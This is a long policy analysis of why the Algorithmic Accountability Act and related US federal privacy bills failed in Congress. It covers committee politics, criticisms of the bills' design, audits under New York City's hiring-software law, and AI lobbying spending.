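Members often introduce bills to show voters and interest groups where they stand, which the political scientist David Mayhew called "position taking" in 1974. Some of the sponsors' publicity fits this description. Rep. Yvette Clarke's office said in the headline of *Clarke, Wyden and Booker Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022) that the bill would "set the stage" for future oversight. Sen. Ron Wyden's office used almost the same words in *Wyden, Booker and Clarke Introduce Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), but included legislation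 as well as oversight. Sponsors who expected a vote soon would probably have emphasized what the bill itself would do.

The 2025 version is the clearest case. Its sponsors reintroduced the bill when Republicans controlled every committee, though no Republican had ever supported it. They can hardly have expected it to move before the next election, but reintroducing a bill keeps it current for a later Congress to take up.

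The sponsors seem to have been more serious about passing the earlier versions. In 2019 Wyden said he hoped the Senate would "promptly consider and pass" the bill. The sponsors then spent part of the next three years consulting experts and rewriting it in detail, which they would not have needed to do just to state a position. They may well have wanted both a law and the publicity. The legislative record is not enough to determine their motives, because a bill that a chair ignores has the same record whatever its sponsors wanted.

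### Bad odds, or a bad bill?

These explanations may be unnecessary, because most bills never get out of committee. In 2021 and 2022, the Senate Commerce Committee received 526 bills and reported or discharged 77, or about one in seven. (To discharge a bill is to release it without a committee vote.) In the next Congress, 60 of 501 bills got out, or about one in eight, according to the committee's *Legislative Activities Report* (2025), though a table in the same report gives 48 instead of 60.

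At those rates, it was normal for the Algorithmic Accountability Act to fail twice under Cantwell, even with a Democrat as chair. But the average does not explain why a particular bill fails. The bills that chairs pass over have something in common more often than chance would suggest.

Committees may avoid bills that impose binding rules on business. The AI Accountability Act, a 2023 House bill, seems to support this explanation. It had only three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, according to LegiScan's *AI Accountability Act* (2023), yet by that October the Republican-led Energy and Commerce Committee had sent it to the full House. The bill called for a Commerce Department agency to study how to hold AI systems accountable and imposed no requirements on companies. However, its bipartisan sponsorship could also explain why it advanced.

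The children's safety and privacy bills of 2022 help separate the two explanations. Both would have imposed real duties on companies, but they had sponsors from each party and got markups. The Algorithmic Accountability Act and the related Democratic bills on algorithms would also have imposed duties, but they had no Republican sponsors and got no markup. This is only a handful of cases, and they differ in many other ways. Parents, for instance, are a more sympathetic lobby than rejected loan applicants. Still, the pattern suggests that one-party support hurt the bill's chances more than its regulation of business did.

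The cases do not show why Republicans stayed away. They may have objected to the duties, or to the clause that left stricter state laws in force. Companies may have persuaded them, or the sponsors may not have tried hard to recruit them. A sponsor list does not show which explanation is right, because Republican support depended partly on what the bill contained. The sponsors might have had to accept weaker duties or a limit on state laws to win that support.

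## Were the objections to the bill's design sound?

Critics found real flaws in the 2019 bill, and the 2022 rewrite fixed several of them. The rewrite still did not say how much bias is too much, and it left companies to examine themselves. New York City has required a narrower check on hiring software since 2023, and the results there show that such a law may achieve little when officials barely enforce it. But design flaws probably do not explain why the bill never got a vote, because fixing some of them won it no Republican support.

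### Did the bill cover too much ordinary software?

Under the 2019 bill, a database could count as high-risk simply because it held sensitive information, such as gender, about many people. In *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act*, Joshua New of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, pointed out that a clothing store might use such data only to decide how to divide its floor space. In *An Examination of the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019*, Mark MacCarthy (2019) found the bill's definitions broad enough to include search engines, ad targeting and fraud detection.

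This objection was sound, and the 2022 version answered most of it by covering only software that companies use for critical decisions. The clothing store would have no duties under that version. A fraud detector would be covered if it helped a lender turn down applicants, but probably not if it only flagged suspicious purchases.

The definition of an automated decision system stayed broad enough to include a spreadsheet. Mökander, Juneja and colleagues (2022), in *The US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 vs. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, defended that choice, arguing that automation is a matter of degree and that a definition tied to no particular technology will not go out of date. With such a definition, regulators also do not have to argue about what counts as artificial intelligence.

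New also objected that software companies constantly release small updates and cannot conduct a new study for each one. The later versions describe assessment as ongoing, with an annual report. They also direct the FTC to consider which tests are possible at each stage of a product's development. The FTC would probably still have to decide when an update is large enough to make a system new.

### A rule for software but not for people

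New objected mainly to the bill singling out software. If a decision can seriously harm people, New argued, it should not matter whether a person or a program makes it. New also argued that a stricter rule for programs would discourage companies from using them, even where they are fairer than people.

This objection has some merit. A lender with biased loan officers and no decision software would have no duties under the bill. If it replaced the officers with a fairer program, it would have to complete thirteen assessment tasks and file a yearly report.

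One program can make the same mistake for thousands of applicants at many companies. It is also easier to test than a person, because engineers can rerun it on old applications.

The 2022 version partly met New's objection by making companies compare a new system with the process it replaces. Mökander and colleagues considered this one of the bill's strengths, since human judgment has its own prejudices. But only companies that automated would have to make the comparison, so the imbalance remains. New proposed covering all high-risk decisions, including those that people make without software. That would have made the bill far more ambitious, and New conceded that Congress was unlikely to do it.

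### Companies assessing themselves

The 2019 bill let a company decide at its "sole discretion" whether to publish an assessment, Barbanel noted in *A look at the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019*. Some of the bill's supporters agreed with New that this was a mistake. New wanted companies to publish their assessments with trade secrets removed, so that groups such as Consumer Reports could explain them to the public. Kaminski and Selbst, who generally praised the bill, also wanted more openness. According to MacCarthy, they suggested an FTC report to inform the public without exposing trade secrets.

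The 2022 version included such a report, along with the public repository. Civil rights and privacy groups endorsed it, though some wanted more. The racial justice group Color of Change called companies' own audits "a first step" and said prevention would be key (Office of U.S. Senator Ron Wyden, *Support for the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022*, 2022). The Electronic Privacy Information Center has supported the bill since 2019 (EPIC, 2025). These groups evidently did not consider the bill's limits a reason to oppose it.

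The objection still has force because the company would choose the tests and keep the full study. Mökander and colleagues warned that a company might stop collecting data on race or sex to avoid comparing groups. They also cited research in which people designed discriminatory algorithms that passed standard fairness audits. Such algorithms could fool an outside auditor too.

Clarke has since pursued a stronger approach in a separate bill. According to the machine-generated summary in AGORA's *HR 6356 Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), the bill aims to prevent discrimination directly, requires evaluations before deployment and creates a private right of action.

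### How much bias is too much?

The 2019 bill left the FTC to define bias, discrimination and unfairness. MacCarthy thought the most important open question was what a company would have to do to "reasonably address" the problems it found. If women were less likely than men to see ads for high-paying jobs, the FTC could have required roughly equal chances of seeing them, which MacCarthy called "a substantial intrusion into the ad marketplace". It could also have accepted much less. A company could not tell from the bill whether it would mainly have to do paperwork or redesign its product.

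The rewrite did not settle this. The sponsors conceded in their own summary (Office of U.S. Senator Tammy Baldwin, *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 Section-by-Section*) that there were no settled norms yet on what is "good enough". Mökander and colleagues noted that the 2022 bill requires companies to compare "performance" between groups but does not make clear what the word means. A lender could therefore report equal approval rates while giving one group smaller loans.

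A single definition of fairness would be hard to write because reasonable measures of it conflict. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 80 in the first group and 60 in the second would repay. A perfectly accurate tool approves exactly those people. It treats everyone who would repay alike, but it approves 80% of the first group and 60% of the second. To make the rates equal, the lender would have to reject some people who would repay or approve some who would default.

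Congress could have chosen a measure for each kind of decision. Leaving the choice to the FTC was defensible while the methods were new, but it meant companies and civil rights groups had to argue over a bill whose practical effect nobody knew.

### Cost, staff and free speech

New warned that the bill would burden companies but gave no estimate of the cost. The Congressional Budget Office normally estimates what a bill would cost the government and businesses only after a committee approves it, so the estimate is missing partly because the bill never got a vote.

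The cost of complying would have varied widely between companies. MacCarthy pointed out that companies often test for disparate impact already to limit their legal risk, and that Amazon discovered the flaw in its recruiting tool this way. Such companies would mainly have had to do more documentation and reporting, while a company that had never tested its software would have had much more to do.

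The bill limits the total cost by exempting most small companies, and critics objected to that too. New saw no reason to exempt a dangerous decision just because a small company made it. Mökander and colleagues worried that large companies could escape the rules by handing decisions to small contractors. The bill's lower threshold for vendors partly closes that gap, but covering every company would have strengthened the objection about cost.

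The 2019 bill also gave the FTC a large new job without new staff. Mökander and colleagues wrote that a policy is only as strong as the institutions behind it, and they thought the FTC was more interested in antitrust and privacy. By then the sponsors had added 75 positions, which they kept in the next version, according to the Office of U.S. Senator Ron Wyden's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023 Summary*. It is hard to judge whether 75 people would be enough without knowing how many companies would file reports.

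A company might also have challenged the reports under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. The 2019 bill was more exposed to this challenge because, as MacCarthy noted, it would have covered the algorithms platforms use to find hate speech and disinformation. The FTC might have required platforms to show that their measures treated Democrats and Republicans alike, though MacCarthy thought this unlikely.

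In 2024 a federal appeals court kept in place an order blocking a similar California requirement, under which online companies had to assess and report the risk that children would see harmful material. The court found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies judge the content of speech, but suggested that reports on other kinds of risk might be acceptable.

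The later versions of the Algorithmic Accountability Act are probably less open to legal challenge, because they concern decisions such as hiring and lending. A company could still object to being required to write down its opinion of likely harms and justify those it leaves in place. A requirement to report how many people it hired or rejected would be easier to defend, since courts give governments more room to make businesses disclose facts.

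### The comparison with the EU AI Act

Mökander and colleagues compared the 2022 bill with the AI Act that the European Commission proposed in 2021. The EU adopted a revised version in 2024, so their comparison does not fully describe the final law.

| | 2022 US bill | 2021 EU proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the main duties | Using software for a critical decision | Supplying or using a "high-risk" AI system |
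| Checks | Impact assessments before and after launch | An assessment before launch that the system meets the law's requirements, then monitoring |
| Who must comply | Large companies and some vendors | Companies of any size and public authorities |
| Small companies | Mostly exempt | Covered, with help to reduce costs |
| Detailed rules | Mostly left to the FTC | Mostly in the law itself |

Mökander and colleagues preferred the American trigger, because ethical problems often come from the way people use software in a decision, not from the software alone. They preferred the EU's coverage. American local governments, for example, use software to help decide which families to investigate for child welfare, and the FTC has no authority over them. They also thought the American bill's frequent use of "to the extent possible" risked weakening it. Overall, they considered the bill pragmatic but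 too modest.

The EU's proposed AI Act was longer, more detailed and in some ways more demanding than the American bill, yet it became law. Mökander and colleagues pointed to its stronger political support, since the EU's executive branch had proposed it, while the American bill had yet to win support in either chamber.

### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and notify the candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and race category, but the law sets no minimum ratio. The calculation compares selection rates in the same way as the federal four-fifths guideline. For tools that only give scores, it uses the share of each group scoring above the median.

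Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether job seekers could find the required information. They randomly sampled 391 employers from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired Cornell University graduates or offered many internships. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the employers' websites and job listings for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then checked the findings and asked the employers to correct any errors. The researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city, 14 had posted audits and 12 notices.

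The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. An employer can therefore decide that its software falls outside the law, and outsiders cannot check. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", because a missing audit could mean either that the employer broke the law or that the law does not apply. Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

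This result weakens the case against broad definitions. The Algorithmic Accountability Act covers software whose output serves as a basis for a decision, even if other factors matter more. An employer could not avoid coverage just by saying that its recruiters also read the résumés.

One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs, apparently because of the law, which is roughly what New had feared. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because the law does not require employers to measure bias among human recruiters.

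The published audits looked favorable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below four-fifths. But in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer that publishes a bad result gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it, and a discrimination suit can cost much more than the maximum city fine, which Wright and colleagues calculated at $547,500 a year.

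A larger study found more signs of unequal results. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find through early November 2024, 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below four-fifths. This is compatible with the earlier finding because one audit contains many ratios, and a single low ratio is enough to put the audit in the 53%.

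The audits were also poor evidence. In 83% of them, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for most. Some auditors used invented data, including randomly generated scores. Employers could also rely on an audit that pooled several companies' data, even if little or none of it came from their own applicants. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), written by employees of an auditing firm, also identifies problems with the law's data requirements and demographic coverage.

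Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year that a tool remains in use. Some employers may have stopped using their tools. The researchers knew of no enforcement action by the city.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 through June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. When they called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the right agency.

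Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. Their firm, DCI Consulting, conducts audits under the law. The city agency cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violators without waiting for complaints.

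The federal bill would avoid some of these problems. It would require companies to report to the FTC and give many vendors duties of their own. Employers might also be more candid because the FTC would not have to publish their reports in full. But FTC staff would have to read the reports and investigate companies that filed none, and the 75 new positions would not guarantee that.

None of this research measured whether hiring became fairer. Wright and colleagues thought the law's most likely benefit was to make employers examine what their tools do and whether they need them.

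### Did any of these flaws stop the bill?

No Republicans signed on to the 2022 rewrite, so unclear drafting was probably not what had kept them away. A committee can also repair a badly worded bill at markup, so a chair who liked the idea had little reason to reject the bill over its definitions. The evidence from New York came too late to explain what happened in 2019 or 2022.

The duty to conduct assessments may have mattered more. New wanted assessments to be voluntary. Under New's plan, the FTC would presume that a company following its guidelines had meant no harm, and would give it perhaps 30 or 60 days to fix a problem before taking action. Color of Change considered even mandatory assessments only a start. The sponsors could not have satisfied both sides with better wording, because they disagreed about how much to regulate.

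Two of the analyses that found flaws in the bill also predicted it would stall, and both gave mainly political reasons. MacCarthy wrote in October 2019 that Republican chairs were unlikely to take up a bill with no Republican cosponsor. Mökander and colleagues cited the parties' different goals for technology policy and polling in which support for more regulation of large technology companies fell from 56% in April 2021 to 44% in May 2022.

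MacCarthy thought the bill's best chance of passing was as part of a national privacy law, which both chambers were then considering. Many members of the Congressional Black Caucus were concerned about algorithmic bias, and MacCarthy believed they had enough influence in the House to block a privacy bill that ignored the issue.

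## Why did the same requirements fail inside the federal privacy bills?

MacCarthy was right that a privacy bill was the best route. In July 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a national privacy bill that would have made large companies assess their algorithms. The full House never voted on it, and a successor lost its algorithm rules in 2024 before it failed too. In 2022 the algorithm rules were a smaller obstacle than the fight among members and state officials over whether the law should override state privacy laws and how far individuals should be able to sue under it.

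### What section 207 required

Frank Pallone introduced the American Data Privacy and Protection Act in June 2022 with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the senior Republican on his committee. Most of the bill dealt with ordinary privacy. It would have let companies collect only the data they reasonably needed to provide a service or to serve one of 17 other permitted purposes, and it would have let people see, correct and delete what companies held about them.

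Section 207 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) dealt with civil rights and algorithms. The version that the committee sent to the House would have barred companies from using personal data to discriminate by race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability when offering goods or services. The Algorithmic Accountability Act had no such ban. Existing laws already covered housing, jobs and credit, but the ban would also have applied to, for example, an online store that used shoppers' data to offer worse deals to one racial group.

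The section also required any company or vendor that knowingly developed an algorithm for consequential decisions to examine its design and training data before putting it to use. A "large data holder" also had to assess its algorithms every year if they posed a consequential risk of harm. To count as a large data holder, a company needed at least $250 million in annual revenue and either data on millions of people or sensitive data on a smaller number, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *The American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022).

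The yearly assessment had to describe the algorithm's purpose, data and results, and explain why the company needed it. It also had to say what the company was doing about possible harms, including disparate impact by race, sex or political party registration. Including party registration probably made the requirement easier for Republicans to accept.

| | Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 | Section 207 |
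|---|---|---|
| Ban on discrimination | None | Yes, in goods and services |
| Who must do yearly studies | Companies with over $50 million in receipts, among others | Companies with at least $250 million in revenue and a lot of data |
| Résumé-screening software | Covered | Mostly excluded |
| Nonprofits | Mostly excluded | Covered |
| What the FTC receives | A summary report | The full assessment |
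| What the public sees | Part of each report, in a repository | A summary, if the company chooses to publish one |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Mostly overridden, with exceptions |

Neither bill was clearly the stronger one. The $60 million online lender described earlier would have been exempt from the yearly assessment under section 207, although its vendor would probably have had to evaluate the scoring tool before selling it. But if the lender had found discrimination, documenting it would not have been enough, because the ban applied to companies of every size. Mayer Brown said the bill left unclear which legal test for discrimination would apply, so the argument over how much bias is too much would have continued.

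The bill that came closest to passing had its biggest gap in hiring. Its definition of personal data left out information that employers collect from job applicants and use only for hiring. The HR Policy Association, an employers' group that had long sought the exclusion of employee data, welcomed it in *House Panel Passes Data Privacy Bill with Strong Bipartisan Support*. The bill could still have covered software that steered job ads, but it mostly would not have covered employers' résumé-ranking tools, the best-known example of the problem.

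The committee also weakened the studies by dropping an earlier provision that told companies to use independent outside auditors where possible. *ADPPA's algorithmic impact assessments are too weak to protect civil rights*, published by the advocacy newsletter The Nexus of Privacy, called the auditors a vital requirement and argued for restoring them. Most civil rights groups were more positive. Brody (2022), testifying for the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, told the House committee that the bill would be "a major advancement for the public good" and praised both the ban and the testing of algorithms.

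### The trade behind the 53–2 vote

The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) explained that disputes over preemption and the private right of action had impeded earlier attempts at a national privacy law. Business groups wanted one national set of rules and feared class actions. Consumer groups did not want Congress to override the strongest state laws, and doubted that regulators had the staff or the will to enforce a federal law alone.

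In 2021 each party had its own proposal. Maria Cantwell's Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act would have let people sue and overridden only weaker state laws. House Republicans' draft, the Control Our Data Act, would have overridden state privacy laws and allowed no private suits. In the compromise between Pallone and McMorris Rodgers, Republicans accepted private lawsuits and Democrats accepted a federal standard that states could not exceed.

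The bill limited both the right to sue and the preemption of state law. People would have had to wait until two years after the bill became law to sue, and to notify the FTC or their state attorney general first. In some cases they would also have had to give the company a chance to fix the problem. According to Mayer Brown, they could not have sued over the algorithm assessments at all. The bill also exempted 16 categories of state law from preemption, along with a few named statutes, such as the Illinois law on fingerprints and face scans.

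The July 20 committee vote suggests this was a good trade for most members. Both votes against the bill came from California Democrats.

### California and the speaker

Congress would have overridden the general privacy laws of five states, including California's, which voters had strengthened in 2020. California's governor, attorney general, legislative leaders and privacy agency all wrote to Speaker Nancy Pelosi and House Republican leader Kevin McCarthy, who both represented California. The attorney general and nine other state attorneys general asked Congress to set minimum standards that states could exceed, so that states could keep up with new technology. Mayer Brown noted that state attorneys general also wanted room to pass their own AI rules later.

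Their case was weaker on California's existing law than on laws the state might pass later. California let people opt out of some automated decisions, which the federal bill did not. But Californians could sue under their own privacy law only over data breaches, while the federal bill preserved those suits and added a broader right to sue. Experts, including a former FTC chair, doubted that California's law was stronger. It was much harder to dispute the objection that California would lose the power to pass stronger protections, because Congress had never passed a general privacy law and might not update this one for decades.

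Pelosi sided with California. In a statement on September 1, 2022, she said the bill did not guarantee Californians the same essential protections as their state's law, and promised to keep working with Pallone on it. She did not schedule a vote. About one in five House Democrats represented California, so a vote would have split her party along state lines and put her at odds with her own governor two months before an election.

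A week earlier, 48 public interest groups had urged Pelosi to move the bill. They called it a "meaningful compromise" and warned that failure might set the issue back for years. No general privacy bill has cleared a full committee in either chamber since then.

### Cantwell and the Senate

Even if the House had passed the bill, it would still have had to get through Cantwell's committee in the Senate, and she said it had "major enforcement holes". Some are clear from the text. People would have had to wait two years to sue, and companies could still have used contracts to send most adults' complaints to private arbitration, because the bill voided such clauses only for people under 18. Cantwell and Brian Schatz, another Democrat on the committee, also wanted a broader "duty of loyalty", which would have barred companies from using people's data in ways that harmed them.

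Roger Wicker, the committee's senior Republican, supported the bill but could not put it on the agenda, and Cantwell had her own competing bill.

The two Democratic objections were harder to resolve together. The negotiators would have had to strengthen the right to sue to satisfy Cantwell and weaken preemption to satisfy California. Republicans had accepted lawsuits only in return for preemption, so either change would have made the deal less attractive to them, and both together would have brought it close to Cantwell's original bill. Pelosi also had less reason to force a painful vote while the Senate chair opposed the bill.

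The decisive opposition came from Democrats, though it is hard to say whether Pelosi's or Cantwell's mattered more. Pelosi's was enough to prevent a House vote, and Cantwell's would probably have stopped the bill in the Senate.

### The 2024 bill loses its civil rights rules

In April 2024 Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers, who now chaired the House committee, published a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act. With Cantwell as a co-author, the bill had the support of both committee chairs, which its predecessor had lacked.

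Their draft kept the discrimination ban and the algorithm assessments, and strengthened enforcement. Brody told a House hearing that it improved on earlier bills because companies could no longer force discrimination claims into arbitration. The draft also let people opt out of algorithms that used their data to make consequential decisions about them. It still overrode most state privacy laws.

This time the objections came from Republicans. Ted Cruz, who had replaced Wicker as the senior Republican on the Senate committee, said he could not support a privacy bill that empowered trial lawyers or gave the FTC a role in policing diversity. The first objection was to the private right of action, and the second was at least partly to the civil rights rules, which had attracted little Republican opposition in the 2022 committee vote.

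In June the House sponsors released a new draft without the civil rights and algorithm language, apparently to win over Republicans. Eric Null of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told The Record that the change was a "significant step backward" and that the deleted language had been a top priority for civil society for years. MacCleery (2024), writing for the Latino civil rights group UnidosUS in *US Congress Must Restore Fairness Protections to Privacy Bill*, had considered the bill the most promising bipartisan one in several years but now wanted the committee to delay its June 27 markup. Fifty-five national organizations also asked for a delay.

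The full committee never voted on the bill, and it expired in January 2025. The deletion seems to have lost the sponsors more support than it gained. Many of their most committed allies turned away because of it, while House Republican leaders still had reservations about the right to sue, which remained in the bill.

### The Republican bill of 2026

Republicans controlled both chambers from January 2025. In February, the new House committee chair, Brett Guthrie, set up a working group to write a privacy bill (Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, *SECURE Data Act*, 2026). John Joyce of Pennsylvania, who led the group, introduced the bill in April 2026. LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) lists 11 sponsors, all Republicans.

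The bill's algorithm provision is narrow. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026), or SECURE Data Act, would let people opt out of automated profiling that a company uses to deny them health care, rental housing or a job. The company would have to tell them beforehand. But the right would apply only if no human reviews, oversees or takes part in the decision, so a company could avoid it by having an employee look over each rejection.

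The bill covers even less than its short list of decisions suggests. The list leaves out loans. It includes jobs, but other provisions exclude people acting in an employment context and exempt data from job applications. The clearest remaining case is a large landlord whose software automatically rejects applicants, and even there the bill exempts much of the data in credit reports.

The SECURE Data Act does not require companies to assess their algorithms. Its civil rights clause only bars companies from processing data in violation of existing federal discrimination law. The FTC cannot enforce that clause and would have to pass complaints on to other agencies. State attorneys general do not face the same restriction, so they might be able to use the clause in court.

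The bill returns to the Republican position of 2021 on the two old disputes, private lawsuits and preemption of state law. It has no private right of action, and regulators would have to give a company 45 days to correct a violation before suing. It would override any state or local rule that "relates to" its provisions. Tech Policy Press' *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises* objected that the sponsors had abandoned the earlier compromise on lawsuits while keeping broad preemption.

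Pallone made a similar complaint at a hearing in June, saying the "sweeping" preemption would cancel state laws on subjects as different as robocalls, civil rights and children's safety, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Gus Bilirakis, the Republican who chaired the subcommittee, replied in effect that 22 different state privacy laws confuse businesses and leave people in the other states unprotected. Two Republicans doubted whether consumers really consent to data collection. Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026) reported that Hawaii's consumer protection office also opposed the bill because it would prevent the state from passing stronger rules.

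LegiScan showed no committee vote by late August 2026, and unless the bill passes first, it will expire in January.

### Did each concession cost as much as it gained?

| Bill | Stronger state privacy laws | Private lawsuits | Sponsors | Furthest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act (2021) | Stay in force | Yes | Democrats | Introduced |
| Control Our Data Act (2021) | Overridden | No | Republicans | Draft |
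| American Data Privacy and Protection Act (2022) | Mostly overridden | Yes, after two years | Both parties | Approved by House committee |
| American Privacy Rights Act (2024) | Mostly overridden | Yes | Both parties | Approved by House subcommittee |
| SECURE Data Act (2026) | Overridden | No | Republicans | House hearing |

The privacy bills that let individuals sue in exchange for preempting state laws got further than the bills that gave one party everything it wanted. The 2022 bill won 53 of 55 votes in committee, so its concessions must have gained more supporters there than they lost.

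The American Data Privacy and Protection Act failed in 2022 because it lacked the support of Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who controlled the House floor schedule, and Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. In 2024 the sponsors of its successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, had Cantwell's support but met Republican resistance. They tried to overcome it by removing the civil rights and algorithm provisions, and lost the support of civil rights groups as a result.

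The dispute over state law hurt the algorithm rules even when few members objected to them. The rules were a small part of a large bill, and their supporters could not separate them from that dispute. By 2024 they had become something to concede in negotiations. A stand-alone bill avoids that problem but, as Clarke and Wyden had found, lacks a privacy law's broad support.

### Did Congress simply run out of time?

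A simpler explanation is that the bill ran out of time. The House committee approved the 2022 bill shortly before the August recess, in an election year, and by October Mayer Brown thought Congress was unlikely to pass it that year. The committee did not formally report the bill until December 30, four days before the Congress ended. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2022) shows that it went onto the House calendar the same day.

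But more than five months passed between the committee vote and the end of that Congress. The House can pass a bill after 40 minutes of debate if two-thirds of the members voting agree, and it passes many bills this way. If Pelosi had supported the 2022 bill, the House could almost certainly have found the time. The late committee report looks more like a result of the deadlock than its cause, since nobody needed it while no vote was expected.

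Floor time was a more serious constraint in the Senate, but mainly because opponents could have used it up. A lack of floor time cannot explain why the 2024 bill or the SECURE Data Act stalled, since neither got through a full committee.

House leaders did take up a related subject, children's online safety, in 2026. In June, Energy and Commerce leaders from both parties agreed to revise a bill to address Democrats' concerns about privacy and state laws, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026). The House passed children's privacy and safety legislation soon afterward. Key senators already opposed it because they thought it did too little to hold large technology companies accountable, according to Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate*.

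## What did companies lobby for, and how much did it matter?

Business lobbyists mainly demanded one national standard and no private lawsuits, the same two demands that divided members over the privacy bills. Business was less united on impact assessments. Some large software companies told Congress they could accept them, while other groups preferred to rely on existing law. Opponents of the Algorithmic Accountability Act could block it easily, because they only needed a committee chair to take no action on it.

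### What a lobbying report contains

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, lobbying firms and organizations with their own lobbyists report to Congress every quarter. In each report, they list the client, the lobbyists, the subjects and usually the bills, along with the chambers and agencies they contacted. They also give a total dollar amount for the quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000. They don't have to disclose whether the client supported or opposed a bill, or how much of the money went to lobbying on it.

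The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, reported a single figure of $13.93 million for April to June 2024, covering bills on aviation, banking, bankruptcy, patents and much else, so readers can learn little about what it spent on any one issue. The total also includes work on state legislation and appeals to the public, because the Chamber uses an accounting method from tax law that counts them along with federal lobbying.

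Some organizations did list the Algorithmic Accountability Act by number. ProPublica's *Lobbying by American Civil Liberties Union* shows that the group listed both 2019 bills. It also listed a privacy bill by Republican Marsha Blackburn that would have overridden state laws and one by Democrat Edward Markey that would have left them in force. The group can hardly have favored both privacy bills, but its entries for them look the same. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Color Of Change* shows that the racial justice group listed Clarke's 2022 bill, but its support is clear only because it also endorsed the bill publicly. Counting the organizations that listed the bill would therefore measure interest in it rather than opposition.

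Such a count would also miss some lobbying. In *Which bills are lobbied?* (2020), Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma trained software to predict whether lobbyists had worked on a bill. It was right 78% of the time, and 88% when it only had to tell heavily lobbied bills from the rest. It also flagged many bills that no lobbyist had reported working on. Some of these were surely errors, but the researchers concluded that a considerable amount of lobbying goes unreported. Some of this is legal, because a person who spends less than a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying doesn't have to register.

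### A boom that came after the first two bills

OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, counted about 160 organizations lobbying on AI in 2022, about 460 in 2023 and about 650 in 2024. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) found that lobbyist activity on AI had grown by 265% in three years and that the clients came from almost every sector. Bloomberg Government estimated that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record.

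Much of this lobbying had little to do with decisions about jobs or loans. Public Citizen's figures include lobbying on data centers. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to protect musicians' copyrights from AI companies, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, about as much as some large technology companies.

The developers of frontier AI were late to arrive. Anthropic began lobbying in 2023 and spent $210,000 that year, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. It and OpenAI have since expanded quickly:

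| Reported federal lobbying | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $360,000 | $560,000 |
| April–June 2025 | $910,000 | $620,000 |
| January–March 2026 | $1.6 million | $1 million |
| April–June 2026 | $1.97 million | $1.2 million |

The 2025 figures come from Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* (2025), which also reported that OpenAI's nonprofit arm spent another $150,000 in the second quarter. The early 2026 figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and the latest come from Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day*. The older technology companies still spend much more. Meta spent nearly $6 million from April through June 2026, while Alphabet spent $5.3 million and paid for 111 lobbyists.

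Lobbying spending kept growing from July through September, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

Anthropic's lobbying cannot explain the bill's early failures, because the company did not exist in 2019 and had no lobbying operation when the 2022 version died. Any business lobbying that hurt those versions came from older companies and trade groups. In 2023, corporations and corporate-aligned trade groups hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI, according to Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*. The Chamber had the most, with 81, followed by the financial software company Intuit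 with 64 and Microsoft with 60.

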